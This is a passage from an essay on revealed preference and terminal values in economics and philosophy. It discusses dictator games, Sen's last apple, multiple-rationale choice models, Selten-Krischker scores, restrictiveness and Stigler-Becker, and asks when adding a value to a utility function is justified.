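Giving $1 leaves the dictator with $9 and the other person with $6 in all three versions. Suppose a dictator cares only about these final amounts and has convex preferences, so that she likes each transfer less the further it is from her favourite. If her favourite is to give $1, she likes taking $1 even less than giving nothing, which she already turned down. Adding the option to take shouldn't stop such a dictator from giving, yet most people who gave in the first version would apparently have given nothing in the third.

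Keeping everything is the meanest choice when dictators can only give, but it looks quite restrained when they can take $5. So many people who gave in the first version seem to have done so partly to avoid making the meanest choice. The results don't show that everyone is simply greedy, because many dictators who could take money took less than they could.

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?*, also found that people became less generous when they could take their partner's money. One explanation he considered is that people's preferences may depend on which options are available. Another, which he thought fitted his results better, is that people may be looking for clues about what the experimenter expects. A person who has just received some money and a form for giving it away may well conclude that she is supposed to give.

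As with the welded door, the answer depends on what we allow people to value. If they can value only final amounts of money, concern for the other person's payoff can't explain why the option to take reduces giving. If they can value an act together with its alternatives, a dictator may value not being the meanest person she could be, and that value may itself be terminal. An experimenter can test whether she wants to be decent or only to appear decent by letting her decide in complete privacy. In the double-blind studies that Andreoni and Miller discuss, people gave less than usual but still gave something.

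## Can every pattern of choice be explained by adding terminal values?

If we can decide what a utility function includes, we can find one that fits any choices. For example, players in a dictator game who stop giving once they can also take money may want to avoid choosing the meanest option. If they had kept giving, we could have dropped that value, and if they had given more, we could have thought of another.

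### One for what happened, zero for the rest

The quickest way to explain any pattern of choice with terminal values is to give a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which the agent does exactly what it really does, and 0 to every other history. Under this function, everything the agent did was its best option. One example was the version of Ann who carried Ben's shopping because she wanted to do whatever she does. One function of this kind fits a hitchhiker who pays, and a different one fits a hitchhiker who keeps the cent.

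*Morality is not about willpower*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, argues that moral wishes enter a person's utility function in the same way as a taste for ice cream. It describes utility functions as models that we construct to explain behaviour, and says we can fit them to behaviour "arbitrarily well by adding parameters". A critic on the forum described a function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else as a "Texas Sharpshooter" utility function, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The critic pointed out that the same method gives a rock a utility of 1 for lying still and 0 for leaping into the air.

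The critic also denied that this was a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because theirs covers lotteries and must also take values between 0 and 1. Averaging would supply those values, since an even chance of a history worth 1 and a history worth 0 is worth 1/2. But the agent could never choose such a lottery. If it accepts a gamble, every history in which it accepts and then acts as it actually would is worth 1, however the gamble turns out. The function meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions only because those conditions never constrain what the agent does.

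A complete list of ones and zeros would predict every choice the agent makes if we could write it in advance. But we can fill in each entry only after seeing the act, so we can't use the list to predict what the agent will choose tomorrow.

### The last apple

We can also fit any choices by describing outcomes in more and more detail. This usually starts with a sensible correction. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, discussed a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit basket, but would take an apple if there were two. If we list her options as "nothing" and "this apple", she chooses "nothing" in the first case and "this apple" in the second, which violates the weak axiom. Yet her choices make sense, because she likes apples but doesn't like to take the last one.

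Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's goals, values or norms.

We can make the guest's choices consistent by splitting "this apple" into two outcomes, an apple with another left in the basket and the last apple. She prefers the first to taking nothing, but prefers taking nothing to the second. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, instead keep the original options and add a norm that forbids some of them in some situations. The guest then picks the best option the norm permits. When she leaves the last apple, we can't infer whether she likes apples, because the norm ruled that option out. When she takes an apple and leaves another, we can infer that she likes an apple at least as much as nothing.

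Either account could be wrong. If she dislikes taking the last of anything, she should leave the last pear too, and she should take an apple from a basket of five. But both methods can also be made to fit any choices. Bossert and Suzumura allow any norm that leaves at least one permitted option in each situation. A norm that forbids everything except what the agent picked meets this requirement and would make any choices look consistent. Their theory is testable only if someone states the norm before looking at the choices.

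### When the menu changes what someone expects

Some reversals can be explained without adding a new value. In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the guest would rather go than stay at home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the guest stays at home. The guest may want the same things as before but has learned something about the host.

Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, give an example from game theory. She chooses a row, he chooses a column at the same time, and each cares only about their own payoff. Her payoff comes first:

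| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 10 | 0, 0 |

Bottom never gives her a higher payoff than Middle and sometimes gives her a lower one, so he doesn't expect her to play it. Right is then the only column that might earn him anything, so she plays Top, for a payoff of 2. If Middle is removed, he can earn something only by playing Centre, so she plays Bottom, for a payoff of 1. She has now chosen each of Top and Bottom when the other was available. An observer who looked only at her choice of rows might think she places a special value on Bottom when Middle is missing, although all she wants is a higher payoff.

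### How finely may we describe an outcome?

Wolfgang Schwarz's *Objects of revealed preference* takes the redescription of options to its limit. In its example, someone takes an apple instead of a banana. They may prefer apples, want to leave the banana for Schwarz, or like to take whatever is on the left. They may also prefer taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris when the alternative is a banana. If we describe options in every detail a person might care about, no option ever comes up twice. Two choices can conflict only if they involve the same options, so choices described this finely can never conflict, and we can't use them to predict the next choice.

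Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people care only about the goods they end up with. Schwarz objects that people care about other things too, so the resulting utility functions often misrepresent what people value. He knows of no good solution.

John Broome proposed a limit in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991). He imagined a man called Maurice who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences seem to go round in a circle. Maurice replies that staying at home is cowardly when he could be climbing a mountain, but not when he could be sightseeing. With "home" split in two, his ranking no longer has a circle:

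1. Staying at home after turning down Rome
2. Visiting Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Staying at home after turning down the mountains

If Maurice may split outcomes whenever he likes, no preferences can be circular, and the rule against circular preferences forbids nothing. Broome suggested that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we could split outcomes freely but require people to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in such a way. Either principle allows the dinner guest to distinguish the last apple from the others, because taking the last one is rude, but not to care that it was Monday, unless Mondays mattered for some further reason.

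Broome used this argument against followers of David Hume, who hold that preferences can be inconsistent with one another but that no single preference is irrational. Their demand for consistency rules nothing out unless there is a limit on splitting, and if they accept Broome's limit, they have to admit that some preferences are irrational in themselves.

James Dreier replied in 1996 that it is enough to find out whether Maurice really cares about the difference. We could ask whether he would rather go mountaineering or stay at home having turned down only Rome. If he would rather stay at home, he chose mountaineering to avoid looking like a coward. But nobody can offer him that choice, since anyone who offers him mountaineering also gives him the chance to turn it down. So we have to ask him or find indirect evidence. For example, if he is worried about looking like a coward, he should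 stay at home when nobody will find out that he could have gone.

Dreier's approach suits an observer who wants to know what Maurice wants, whether or not it is reasonable. A superstitious man may hate taking apples on Mondays. Under Broome's principles his behaviour would count as irrational, but we would predict it better if we included the day of the week in the description of his options. Both philosophers, however, rely on something other than a person's choices to decide which details to include.

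### Several rankings instead of one

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) keeps the descriptions of the options fixed and lets the agent use different rankings on different occasions. A menu is a set of options the agent might have to choose from, and a choice function lists what the agent would pick from every menu. A strict ordering is a ranking without ties.

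A single ordering can explain an agent's choices only if the option it picks from a large menu is also the one it picks from every smaller version of that menu that still includes that option. A restaurant customer described by Luce and Raiffa in 1957 fails this test. He orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two orderings explain his choices, one for restaurants that serve frog's legs and one for those that don't.

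Kalai and colleagues proved that *n* − 1 orderings are enough to explain any choice function over *n* options, however strange it is. The proof is short:

1. Choose any option *b* that the agent doesn't pick from the full menu.
2. For each of the other *n* − 1 options, write down an ordering that puts it first and *b* second. The rest can come in any order.
3. Whenever the agent picks something other than *b*, use the ordering that puts that option first.
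4. Whenever the agent picks *b*, the menu can't be the full one, so some option is missing. Use the ordering that puts the missing option first. Since *b* comes second, it is the best of what is available.

Suppose someone picks the apple from a menu of an apple, an orange and a pear. We can write down two orderings, one that ranks the fruits apple, pear, orange and another that reverses this. In any pair of fruits, each fruit ranks higher in one of the two orderings, so we can explain whatever the person picks from each pair before seeing the choice.

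Counting the choice functions shows how much a single ordering rules out. Three options give three menus of two and one menu of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions. The three options can be ranked in only 6 ways, so a single ordering can explain only 6 of the 24. With four options, there are six menus of two, four of three and one of four, which gives 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 choice functions.

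| Options | Menus with a real choice | Choice functions | Explained by one ordering | Orderings that explain all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 11 | 20,736 | 24 | 3 |
| 5 | 26 | About 310 billion | 120 | 4 |

With five options, only about one in 2.6 billion possible choice functions fits a single ordering, so we learn a lot about someone if their choices from all 26 menus fit one. Four orderings are enough to explain any choice function, so we learn nothing about someone by finding that four explain their choices.

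Most choice functions also need close to the maximum number of orderings. Kalai and colleagues showed that as the number of options grows, the share that needs fewer than *n* − 1 orderings shrinks to zero. Their formula puts it below 0.2% for 20 options. With only 18 orderings for 20 options, at least two options don't come first in any ordering. We can call them *a* and *b*, with *a* ranked above *b* in no more than half of the orderings. Suppose a menu contains *a*, *b* and the top option of every ordering that ranks *a* above *b*. Then *a* doesn't come first among the menu's options in any ordering, because each ordering ranks either *b* or its own top option above *a*. An agent whose choices fit the 18 orderings can therefore never pick *a* from such a menu. There are at least 512 such menus, and someone choosing at random would almost certainly pick *a* from at least one of them.

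These proportions treat every choice function as equally likely, but people don't choose at random. Just two orderings can explain the choices of the customer who switches to steak when he sees frog's legs, however long the menu is. In general, the fewer orderings an explanation uses compared with *n* − 1, the more informative it is.

But an explanation that uses few orderings isn't always sensible. Suppose someone always chooses the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy. If we number four slices from largest to smallest, two orderings explain every choice: 2, 1, 4, 3 and 3, 4, 1, 2. Neither resembles anything a person would want from a cake, and with eight slices we would need a third. Once we know the person doesn't want to seem greedy, one value explains all the choices. Kalai and colleagues agree that in such cases we should correct our description of the options instead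 of counting orderings.

Other models combine several utility functions in every choice, as if a person had several selves deciding together. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* shows that, under one further assumption, at most five utility functions, or "reasons", are generally needed for each "mistake", meaning each departure from a single consistent ranking. These models can also explain very irregular behaviour if we add more reasons for each mistake we find.

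### Does every act serve the agent's own wishes?

Psychological egoism is the view that people always act ultimately for their own benefit. A common argument for it is that if Ann helped Ben because she wanted to, then helping satisfied one of her wishes, so she did it for herself.

The argument rests on a confusion between who has a wish and what the wish is for. If Ann wants Ben to be better off, she has a wish for his benefit. In the utility functions we have been using, she puts a positive weight on his payoff, and calling that weight selfish doesn't change its sign or what she will do.

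Some versions of egoism do make predictions. According to one, people help only to escape the distress of watching someone suffer. Batson's experiment counts against this version, because most students who felt similar to Elaine offered to take her place even when they could easily leave. An egoist can answer that these students were satisfying a wish to help. But the same explanation would fit if only one student had offered, since the others would have been satisfying a wish to leave.

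Putting every motive into a single utility function doesn't commit anyone to egoism. *Morality is not about willpower* uses a single function, but rejects the idea that people leave some pie for others only because they fear the social penalties for taking it all. If that were true, the post argues, their morals would vanish when nobody was looking. An experimenter could test that prediction, and it doesn't follow from the fact that some utility function fits people's choices.

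### What "unfalsifiable" means

An account of what an agent wants is unfalsifiable if no possible choice would count against it. Such an account may still be true, and perhaps every deliberate act does serve some wish of the person who performs it. But Ann's stopping to help Ben is no evidence for this account, because it would have fitted equally well if she had walked past him.

An account can be hard to test without being unfalsifiable. Nobody can build the perfect predictor in SilasBarta's story, but the theory still predicts that a self-interested traveller who compares policies would keep his money if the driver rescued everyone. If he paid, that would count against the theory.

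Whether someone's choices can refute a claim about their utility function depends on how specific the claim is. Suppose we say that Ann's utility is her own coins plus half of Ben's. If she refuses to pay 4 coins to give him 10, and she understood the offer and made no mistake, we were wrong. But if we say only that some utility function explains her choices, and we can decide later which outcomes it distinguishes, neither choice can prove us wrong.

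### Maximisation as a framework

The economist Lawrence Boland defended this second kind of claim in 1981. He argued that it was futile to criticise economists for assuming that "For all decision makers there is something they maximize", because the assumption can't be tested. We can never confirm it, since we can't examine every decision maker, and he thought we can't refute it either, since a person might always be maximising something else. Economists can then use maximisation as a framework for building models of particular buyers or firms, and test those models.

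Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, showed that Boland's logic was faulty. Testing acids one by one can't refute the statement that for every metal there is some acid that dissolves it, because however many fail, another might succeed. But utility functions don't have to be tested one by one, because a circle of three choices, like those of the shopper who preferred rice to beans, beans to lentils and lentils to rice, can rule out all of them at once.

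Dasgupta and colleagues make the same point with an example. Suppose someone claims that for every person raised outside a clinic, some air pollutant they breathed in their first year makes everyone exposed to it at that age completely bald by 25. One 30-year-old with hair who was raised outside a clinic refutes this, even if we can't identify any of the pollutants. They also reject Bruce Caldwell's defence of Boland's conclusion. Caldwell thought the assumption was untestable because it doesn't specify what people maximise, and compared it to saying that they maximise "glitch" when nobody knows what glitch is. But a ranking can't go round in a circle, even if we don't know what it is based on.

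Boland replied that economists can always explain away a contradiction by proposing another utility function. No function over the same baskets can fit Mongin's circle, so the new function has to distinguish outcomes that the old one treated as the same. Dasgupta and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Boland's with a different argument. A contradiction may mean that the agent chose inconsistently, or that the observer did not list the options as the agent sees them.

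In their example, a man chooses beef stew over rice salad on some days and rice salad over beef stew on others. He seems inconsistent until we notice that he eats the stew on cold days. Infinitely many details like the weather could matter, and we can't check them all. For the same reason, we can't confirm that somebody is consistent, because choices that fit together under our description might conflict under the one that matters to the agent. Dasgupta and colleagues note that scientists face a similar difficulty whenever they test a hypothesis, since something else about the experiment may have gone wrong.

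The framework defence works for models that specify the outcomes in advance. Andreoni and Miller assumed that people cared about two payoffs, so their participants could fail the test, as most of the simulated random choosers did. List's result was a problem for a model of this kind because dictators stopped giving when they were also allowed to take. Economists can respond with a new model in which people also want to avoid choosing the meanest option available. They can test it by adding an even meaner option that nobody would want to choose. If dictators then keep more for themselves, the new model has made a correct prediction. If the added option makes no difference, economists can drop the new value and keep the framework.

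But a model's success isn't evidence for a framework that would have been kept if the model had failed. Andreoni and Miller's utility functions predicted how often people cooperated in another study, which supports those functions but not the claim that everybody maximises something. Other frameworks also produce testable models. The self-interested hitchhiker who compares policies has an exact highest price he will pay for each level of the driver's accuracy, and we found it by changing how he decides, without adding terminal values.

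## What does an extra terminal value cost, and when is it worth it?

Each terminal value we add to a utility function lets it fit more possible choices, so we learn less when it fits the ones we see. We can measure this loss by calculating how probable someone's choices were, under a given account of their values, before anyone saw them.

### The cost in probability

An agent choosing among three options can produce 24 patterns of choice, 6 of which fit a ranking. Suppose one observer claims only that the agent will pick something from every menu, while another claims that the agent has a ranking. If neither observer expects any allowed pattern more than another, each pattern has a probability of 1/24 under the first claim, and each of the 6 that fit a ranking has a probability of 1/6 under the second. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply our earlier odds between the claims by the ratio of the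 probabilities of the observed choices under each claim. So if the choices fit a ranking, the odds shift by a factor of 4 in favour of the second claim. With four options, only 24 of the 20,736 patterns fit a ranking, so the odds shift by a factor of 864.

The strict claim is also risky because it gives the other 18 patterns zero probability. Observing any one of them would refute it unless we allow for mistakes.

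These ratios assume that we spread the probability evenly. Someone who allows all 24 patterns may still expect most people to be consistent. If she puts half her probability on the 6 consistent patterns, each gets 1/12, and observing one of them favors the strict claim by only 2 to 1. A claim therefore loses support by giving probability to outcomes that don't happen, not merely by allowing them.

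To apply this to terminal values, suppose Ann gets ten chances to give Ben 10 coins, one at each whole-number price from 1 to 10 coins. She can pay or refuse each time, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of choices.

| Account of what Ann wants | Patterns it allows | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own coins | 1 | 1 |
| Her own coins, plus Ben's coins times a fixed weight | 11 | 1/11 |
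| Her own coins, plus a separate value for each gift | 1,024 | 1/1,024 |

With a fixed weight, Ann pays up to some highest price and refuses everything above it, so only eleven patterns of choices are possible. If she refuses every offer, her choices favor pure self-interest over the fixed weight by 11 to 1, so the weight was not worth adding. If she pays up to 6 coins and refuses the rest, her choices rule out pure self-interest and favor the fixed weight over the ten separate values by 93 to 1. The fixed weight also implies that she will pay 11 coins, but not 15, to give Ben 20, whereas the separate values imply nothing about a gift of 20 coins.

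One odd choice needn't change which explanation we prefer. Suppose Ann pays at every price up to 5 and also at 7, but refuses at 6, 8, 9 and 10. If we allow a 5% chance of a slip in each choice, her choices still favor the fixed weight over the separate values by about 6 to 1. We could explain the refusal at 6 by saying that Ann dislikes that number, but a slip is a simpler explanation.

### Selten and Krischker's measure

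In 1983, Selten and Krischker proposed a way to penalise flexible models without comparing probabilities. A model's score is the share of the data it fits, called its hit rate, minus the share of all possible data it would fit, called its hit area. A model that fits 80% of people's choices but would fit half of all possible choices scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A utility function that gives every option the same number fits everything and scores 1 − 1 = 0.

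About 90% of Andreoni and Miller's participants satisfied the axioms of revealed preference. Among simulated random choosers facing the same eight budgets as most participants, 22% also satisfied them. The axioms' score is the difference between these rates, about 0.68.

Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2017), in *Revealed Preferences in a Sequential Prisoners’ Dilemma*, explain why Selten later defended simple subtraction. He proved in 1991 that, apart from the choice of zero and unit, it is the only measure that meets four conditions:

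- With the same hit area, a higher hit rate gives a better score.
- With the same hit rate, a smaller hit area gives a better score.
- A model that fits everything, and would fit anything, scores the same as a model that fits nothing and never could.
- The score for two experiments together is a weighted average of their separate scores.

Subtraction gives little credit for very precise predictions. If we reduce a model's hit area from 10% to 0.1% without losing any hits, its score rises by less than 0.1. In the Bayesian calculation, the same change makes each allowed pattern 100 times as probable.

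### Six utility functions in one experiment

Miettinen and colleagues used the measure to compare six utility functions, and a journal version of their study appeared in 2020. Their 96 participants, all students in Zurich, played a sequential prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were as follows, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
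| First player cooperates | 30, 30 | 5, 50 |
| First player defects | 50, 5 | 10, 10 |

As in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment, everyone made choices for both roles and earned money for accurately predicting how other people would respond.

These predictions explain some behaviour that an observer might attribute to values. As second players, 36 participants copied the first player's move and 45 always defected. When they moved first, 92% of the copiers cooperated, compared with 29% of the defectors. But the copiers expected 67% of people to return cooperation, while the defectors expected only 35%, so the copiers would have had more reason to cooperate first even if both groups had the same values.

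Miettinen and colleagues compared these utility functions:

- Self-interest counts only the player's own payoff.
- Altruism adds the other player's payoff, multiplied by a fixed positive weight.
- Inequality aversion subtracts a penalty for being behind and a penalty, no larger, for being ahead.
- Conditional welfare gives the other player's payoff more weight when the player is ahead than when she is behind.
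- Reciprocity is the same as conditional welfare, except that the player cares less about someone who has defected.
- Kantian morality is self-interest plus the Kantian concern that van Leeuwen and Alger measured.

They first sorted the participants into eight groups according to all three of their choices, and gave each group the parameters that fitted the most people. They chose these parameters without considering the hit area, so subtracting it afterwards would have been unfair to some of the functions. They therefore repeated the analysis with four groups based only on the responses, where the parameters with the most hits also give the best score.

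| Utility function | Free parameters | Hit rate, eight groups | Hit rate, four groups | Score, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 28% | 28% | 0.16 |
| Altruism | 1 | 44% | 40% | 0.02 |
| Inequality aversion | 2 | 60% | 53% | 0.28 |
| Conditional welfare | 2 | 82% | 76% | 0.26 |
| Reciprocity | 3 | 83% | 76% | 0.26 |
| Kantian morality | 1 | 83% | 70% | 0.33 |

Altruism is the clearest example of a terminal value whose added flexibility outweighs its gain in fit. It raises the hit rate from 28% to 40%, but it would also have fitted so many other choices that its score is close to zero, well below that of self-interest. It also can't explain any of the 36 copiers, because no single weight *a* on the other player's payoff leads someone both to return cooperation and to respond to defection with defection. Returning cooperation requires 30 + 30*a* ≥ 50 + 5*a*, so *a* must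 be at least 0.8. Responding to defection with defection requires 10 + 10*a* ≥ 5 + 50*a*, so *a* can be at most 1/8.

Reciprocity's third parameter accounts for one more participant than conditional welfare when there are eight groups, but no additional participants when there are four. In the four-group analysis, Kantian morality has a lower hit rate than either but the best score.

Other penalties give different winners. Miettinen and colleagues also let players make random errors and compared the functions with the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which reward a close fit and charge for each parameter. The Bayesian criterion charges more per parameter in a sample of this size. With four groups, reciprocity wins on the Akaike criterion, conditional welfare wins on the Bayesian one, and Kantian morality comes fourth on both. If everyone has to share the same parameters, inequality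 aversion wins on both, and the best weight for altruism is zero. Adding that useless parameter to self-interest worsens the Akaike score from 389 to 391 and the Bayesian score from 393 to 398. (Lower is better.)

We can't tell from this one game which function is right, but altruism came last or close to last in almost every comparison, which is evidence against a fixed concern for others. The participants who cared about the other player seem to have cared more in some situations than in others.

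The number of parameters is also a poor guide to flexibility. Inequality aversion and conditional welfare both have two parameters and differ only in which values they allow those parameters to take. Without these limits, the two are the same function, which fits 95% of the participants.

### Restrictiveness

A test of exact fit can mislead, because a tiny change in purchases can reverse the result. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives an example, restated here with rice and beans. When rice costs 2 per kilo and beans cost 1, a shopper buys 4 kilos of each. When rice costs 1 and beans cost 2, she buys 2 kilos of rice and 5 of beans. These purchases violate the generalised axiom, but they would have satisfied it if she had bought about 3 grams less rice and 7 grams more beans on the first trip. The paper proves that no index of how well purchases fit utility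 maximisation can both change smoothly with the data and give a perfect score only to data that fit exactly.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, therefore measure how closely a model can fit made-up data:

1. Decide which data would be reasonable, given what we already know.
2. Draw many sets of such data at random, with every reasonable set equally likely.
3. Fit the model to each set and record the average error.
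4. Divide this by the average error of a simple baseline model.

They call the result the model's restrictiveness. A restrictiveness of 0 means the model can fit anything, and 1 means it fits made-up data no better than the baseline does.

For example, suppose two models each predict a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The first allows any pair in which the second number is larger. The second divides the pairs into a fine chessboard and allows only those in the black squares. Each model allows half of all pairs, so they have the same hit area. But every pair is close to a black square, so the chessboard model hardly restricts anything. Its restrictiveness is about 0.02, compared with about 0.30 for the first model.

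Fudenberg and colleagues then looked at how 179 people valued 25 lotteries, to predict the average guaranteed amount that people considered as good as each lottery. Their baseline prediction was the lottery's average payout. They also measured each model's completeness, which is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the model achieves on real data.

| Model | Free parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
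|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 95% |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 27% |

In cumulative prospect theory, people overweight some probabilities and underweight others. The theory fits people's actual answers very well, but it would also have fitted most other answers in which people valued better lotteries more highly. Disappointment aversion rules out more possible answers, including many that people actually give.

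We can use the same comparison to decide whether a single parameter is worth adding. One parameter of cumulative prospect theory determines how sharply the weights curve as the probability changes. It greatly improves the fit to real data and adds little flexibility. Another parameter raises or lowers all the weights together, which adds a lot of flexibility but barely improves the fit. We could test a proposed terminal value by comparing how much it improves the fit to real choices and to made-up ones.

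The answer depends on which data we consider reasonable. Fudenberg and colleagues left out responses in which people value a better lottery less, because cumulative prospect theory already implies that they won't. Including them would have given the theory credit for ruling out behaviour that few people expected. They treated the remaining responses as equally likely, partly to stop researchers from choosing a distribution that favours their own model.

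*Model Complexity and Restrictiveness* (Ellis and Neff, 2026) relates restrictiveness to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a model can match a list of coin flips. Computer scientists use Rademacher complexity to limit how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data used to fit it. Ellis and Neff show that restrictiveness can provide a similar guarantee under certain conditions. They also warn against relying on coin flips alone, because with enough flips, every yes-or-no model that rules out some pattern in each large sample looks equally strict. More realistic made-up data can still distinguish such models.

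A model may also fit better without improving the answers we want. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) reports that richer models of consumer demand matched products' market shares more closely but estimated buyers' responses to prices no better. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), there seems to be a general trade-off between completeness and restrictiveness. Fudenberg and colleagues let the researcher decide how much of one to give up for the other.

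### Explaining behaviour without different tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed a stricter policy, under which economists would assume that people's tastes are stable and much alike, and explain differences in behaviour by prices and incomes. They complained that tastes bring "endless degrees of freedom". When two people behave differently, assuming that their tastes are the same makes us keep looking for something else that differs, whereas we would have nothing left to investigate if we put the difference down to taste.

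In their theory, people use goods and time to produce the things they want for their own sake. Records and concert tickets, for example, are instrumental values, wanted as a means of appreciating music. Listening also builds skill, so an experienced listener gets more appreciation from each hour. Because appreciation now takes her less time, she consumes more of it, although her tastes haven't changed.

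Heroin works the other way, because past use makes euphoria harder to produce and each unit of it takes more of the drug. If a user's demand for euphoria hardly falls as euphoria gets harder to produce, he takes more heroin but enjoys less euphoria. Caplan explained an alcoholic's drinking by an exceptionally strong preference for alcohol, whereas Stigler and Becker would look at how drinking changes the difficulty of getting what the alcoholic wants.

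Their approach does lead to predictions. A tax should reduce addicts' use of harmful goods like heroin only slightly, but have a larger effect on goods like music, where past consumption makes future consumption more rewarding. If people follow fashion to gain social distinction, they should do so mainly with things that others can see and that don't last long, such as clothes rather than car pistons.

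However, economists can't see a listener's skill or the cost of a unit of euphoria, so they can invent these as freely as they can invent tastes. Suppose an hour of listening produces *S* units of appreciation and each unit is worth *w* to the listener, so the hour is worth *w* × *S*. One woman may have twice another's skill, or she may have the same skill but value each unit twice as much, and both explanations predict the same listening. Ann's bets raised the same difficulty, because they revealed only the product of a probability and the value of a coin.

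Stigler and Becker acknowledged that nobody could prove their assumption directly, and said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Answering that some people are born with a greater capacity to produce euphoria from alcohol only renames a difference in taste. Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, considers tastes intractable but indispensable to economics, because tastes and expectations together determine what people choose.

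I think the useful part of Stigler and Becker's policy is that it holds something fixed.

If we assume that a listener's tastes stay the same, we have to measure her skill by something other than her listening habits. We could ask her to identify pieces of music, or offer lessons to some listeners and see whether they then listen more. An economist who instead assumed that skill stays the same would likewise have to measure tastes independently of listening habits.

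### SilasBarta and Perplexed on simplicity

SilasBarta and Perplexed disagreed about which account of the hitchhiker assumes less. In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, SilasBarta counts care for the driver as an extra assumption. He doesn't count the limits on the traveller's decision rule, because any account has to assume that the traveller is someone who could have got out of the desert, and the implications of an assumption we already accept are not further assumptions. He argues that if we instead posit a new terminal value for every puzzling choice, our account becomes increasingly ad hoc, until we have to say that someone values keeping a promise that nobody received.

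Perplexed thought SilasBarta was the one adding something unnecessary, because he explained behaviour with constraints as well as utilities. By contrast, experimenters can measure parents' care for their children, and evolution leads us to expect it. Hamilton's theory of kin selection even predicts how much. The benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, has to exceed the loss to the helper. The multiplier is 1/2 for a child or full sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin.

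To see what the disagreement turns on, suppose that each new terminal value makes an account 8 times less likely at the outset, and that a new decision rule makes it 100 times less likely. These numbers are invented, but they let us compare explanations of the hitchhiker, the parents and the silent prisoners:

| What we take for granted | Penalty for new values | Penalty for a new rule | Which is favoured |
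|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and each case needs its own value | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 100 | The rule, by about 5 to 1 |
| Parents care about their children | 8 × 8 = 64 | 100 | Values, by about 1.6 to 1 |
| The same, and one dislike of letting people down covers the other two cases | 8 | 100 | Values, by 12.5 to 1 |
| People have the new decision rule, and each case needs its own value | 512 | 1 | The rule, by 512 to 1 |

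Whether a new value or a new rule is the simpler explanation therefore depends on what we treat as shared background and on how many cases one value or rule can cover. In this example, the new value would be simpler if there were only one case to explain.

SilasBarta is right that both sides must assume the traveller would pay, since otherwise he would still be in the desert. But they don't both have to assume that his decision rule is the reason. Selection could instead have given him a dislike of breaking promises, which would also make him pay. The same objection applies to Perplexed, because kin selection predicts that parents will help their children whether a value or a rule leads them to do it.

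SilasBarta's rule is also incomplete. When Perplexed asked how much weight it gives to links that aren't causal, SilasBarta replied that the exact weight was beyond the scope of his post. Until someone specifies the weight, the rule allows many amounts of sacrifice, and we have to spread its probability over all of them.

We can compare the accounts by what each would need to match behaviour in new situations. A parent stops giving her child a medicine when she learns it is harming the child, and she will change schools if the child is unhappy. A rule that produced this behaviour would have to rank her options by how well the child does, so it would contain the concern for the child that SilasBarta had removed from her utility function.

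The hitchhiker case is the reverse, because anyone who posits a desire to reward accurate predictors has to copy its formula from the comparison of policies. So Perplexed's account is simpler for parents, and SilasBarta's is simpler for a hitchhiker who will pay more to a more accurate driver. If the hitchhiker pays only when he has made a promise, Perplexed's account is simpler for him too.

Simplicity determines only the starting odds. Suppose one account correctly predicts ten yes-or-no choices in a row with certainty, while the other gives each answer a probability of 1/2. The evidence then favours the first account by 1,024 to 1, which is more than enough to reverse any result in the table.

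### When a new value earns its place

A new terminal value is most convincing if someone states it before seeing the choices it is supposed to explain. Suppose we say in advance that a traveller dislikes breaking a promise as much as losing 50 coins. We then predict that he will pay if he has promised 40 coins, but not if he has promised 60. If we set the figure at 50 only after seeing what he pays, we can't count those payments as successful predictions. We may still have found a real value, but we need other choices to test it.

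We should also look for evidence other than the choice. The traveller might tell us that he hates breaking his word, or we might find that he keeps promises to people who will never discover whether he did. A general theory can also help. Kin selection, for example, gives us a reason to expect care for children before we watch any parents. The supposed desire to reward accurate predictors has no such support, because we invented it to match the hitchhiker's payments.

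An extra terminal value should also explain many choices. Ann's single weight on Ben's coins was worth adding because it explained ten gifts and could have explained many more. If we had to change the weight for each gift, we would in effect have ten separate values. A weight that changes can still be worth adding if we can say in advance when it will change, for example if Ann cares less about Ben after he has cheated her.

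Above all, an extra terminal value has to improve our predictions of choices that we didn't use to find it. In van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment, adding reciprocity improved these predictions noticeably and adding Kantian concern barely improved them, so there was more reason to include reciprocity in the utility function.

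## Is there a fact about which utility function is the true one?

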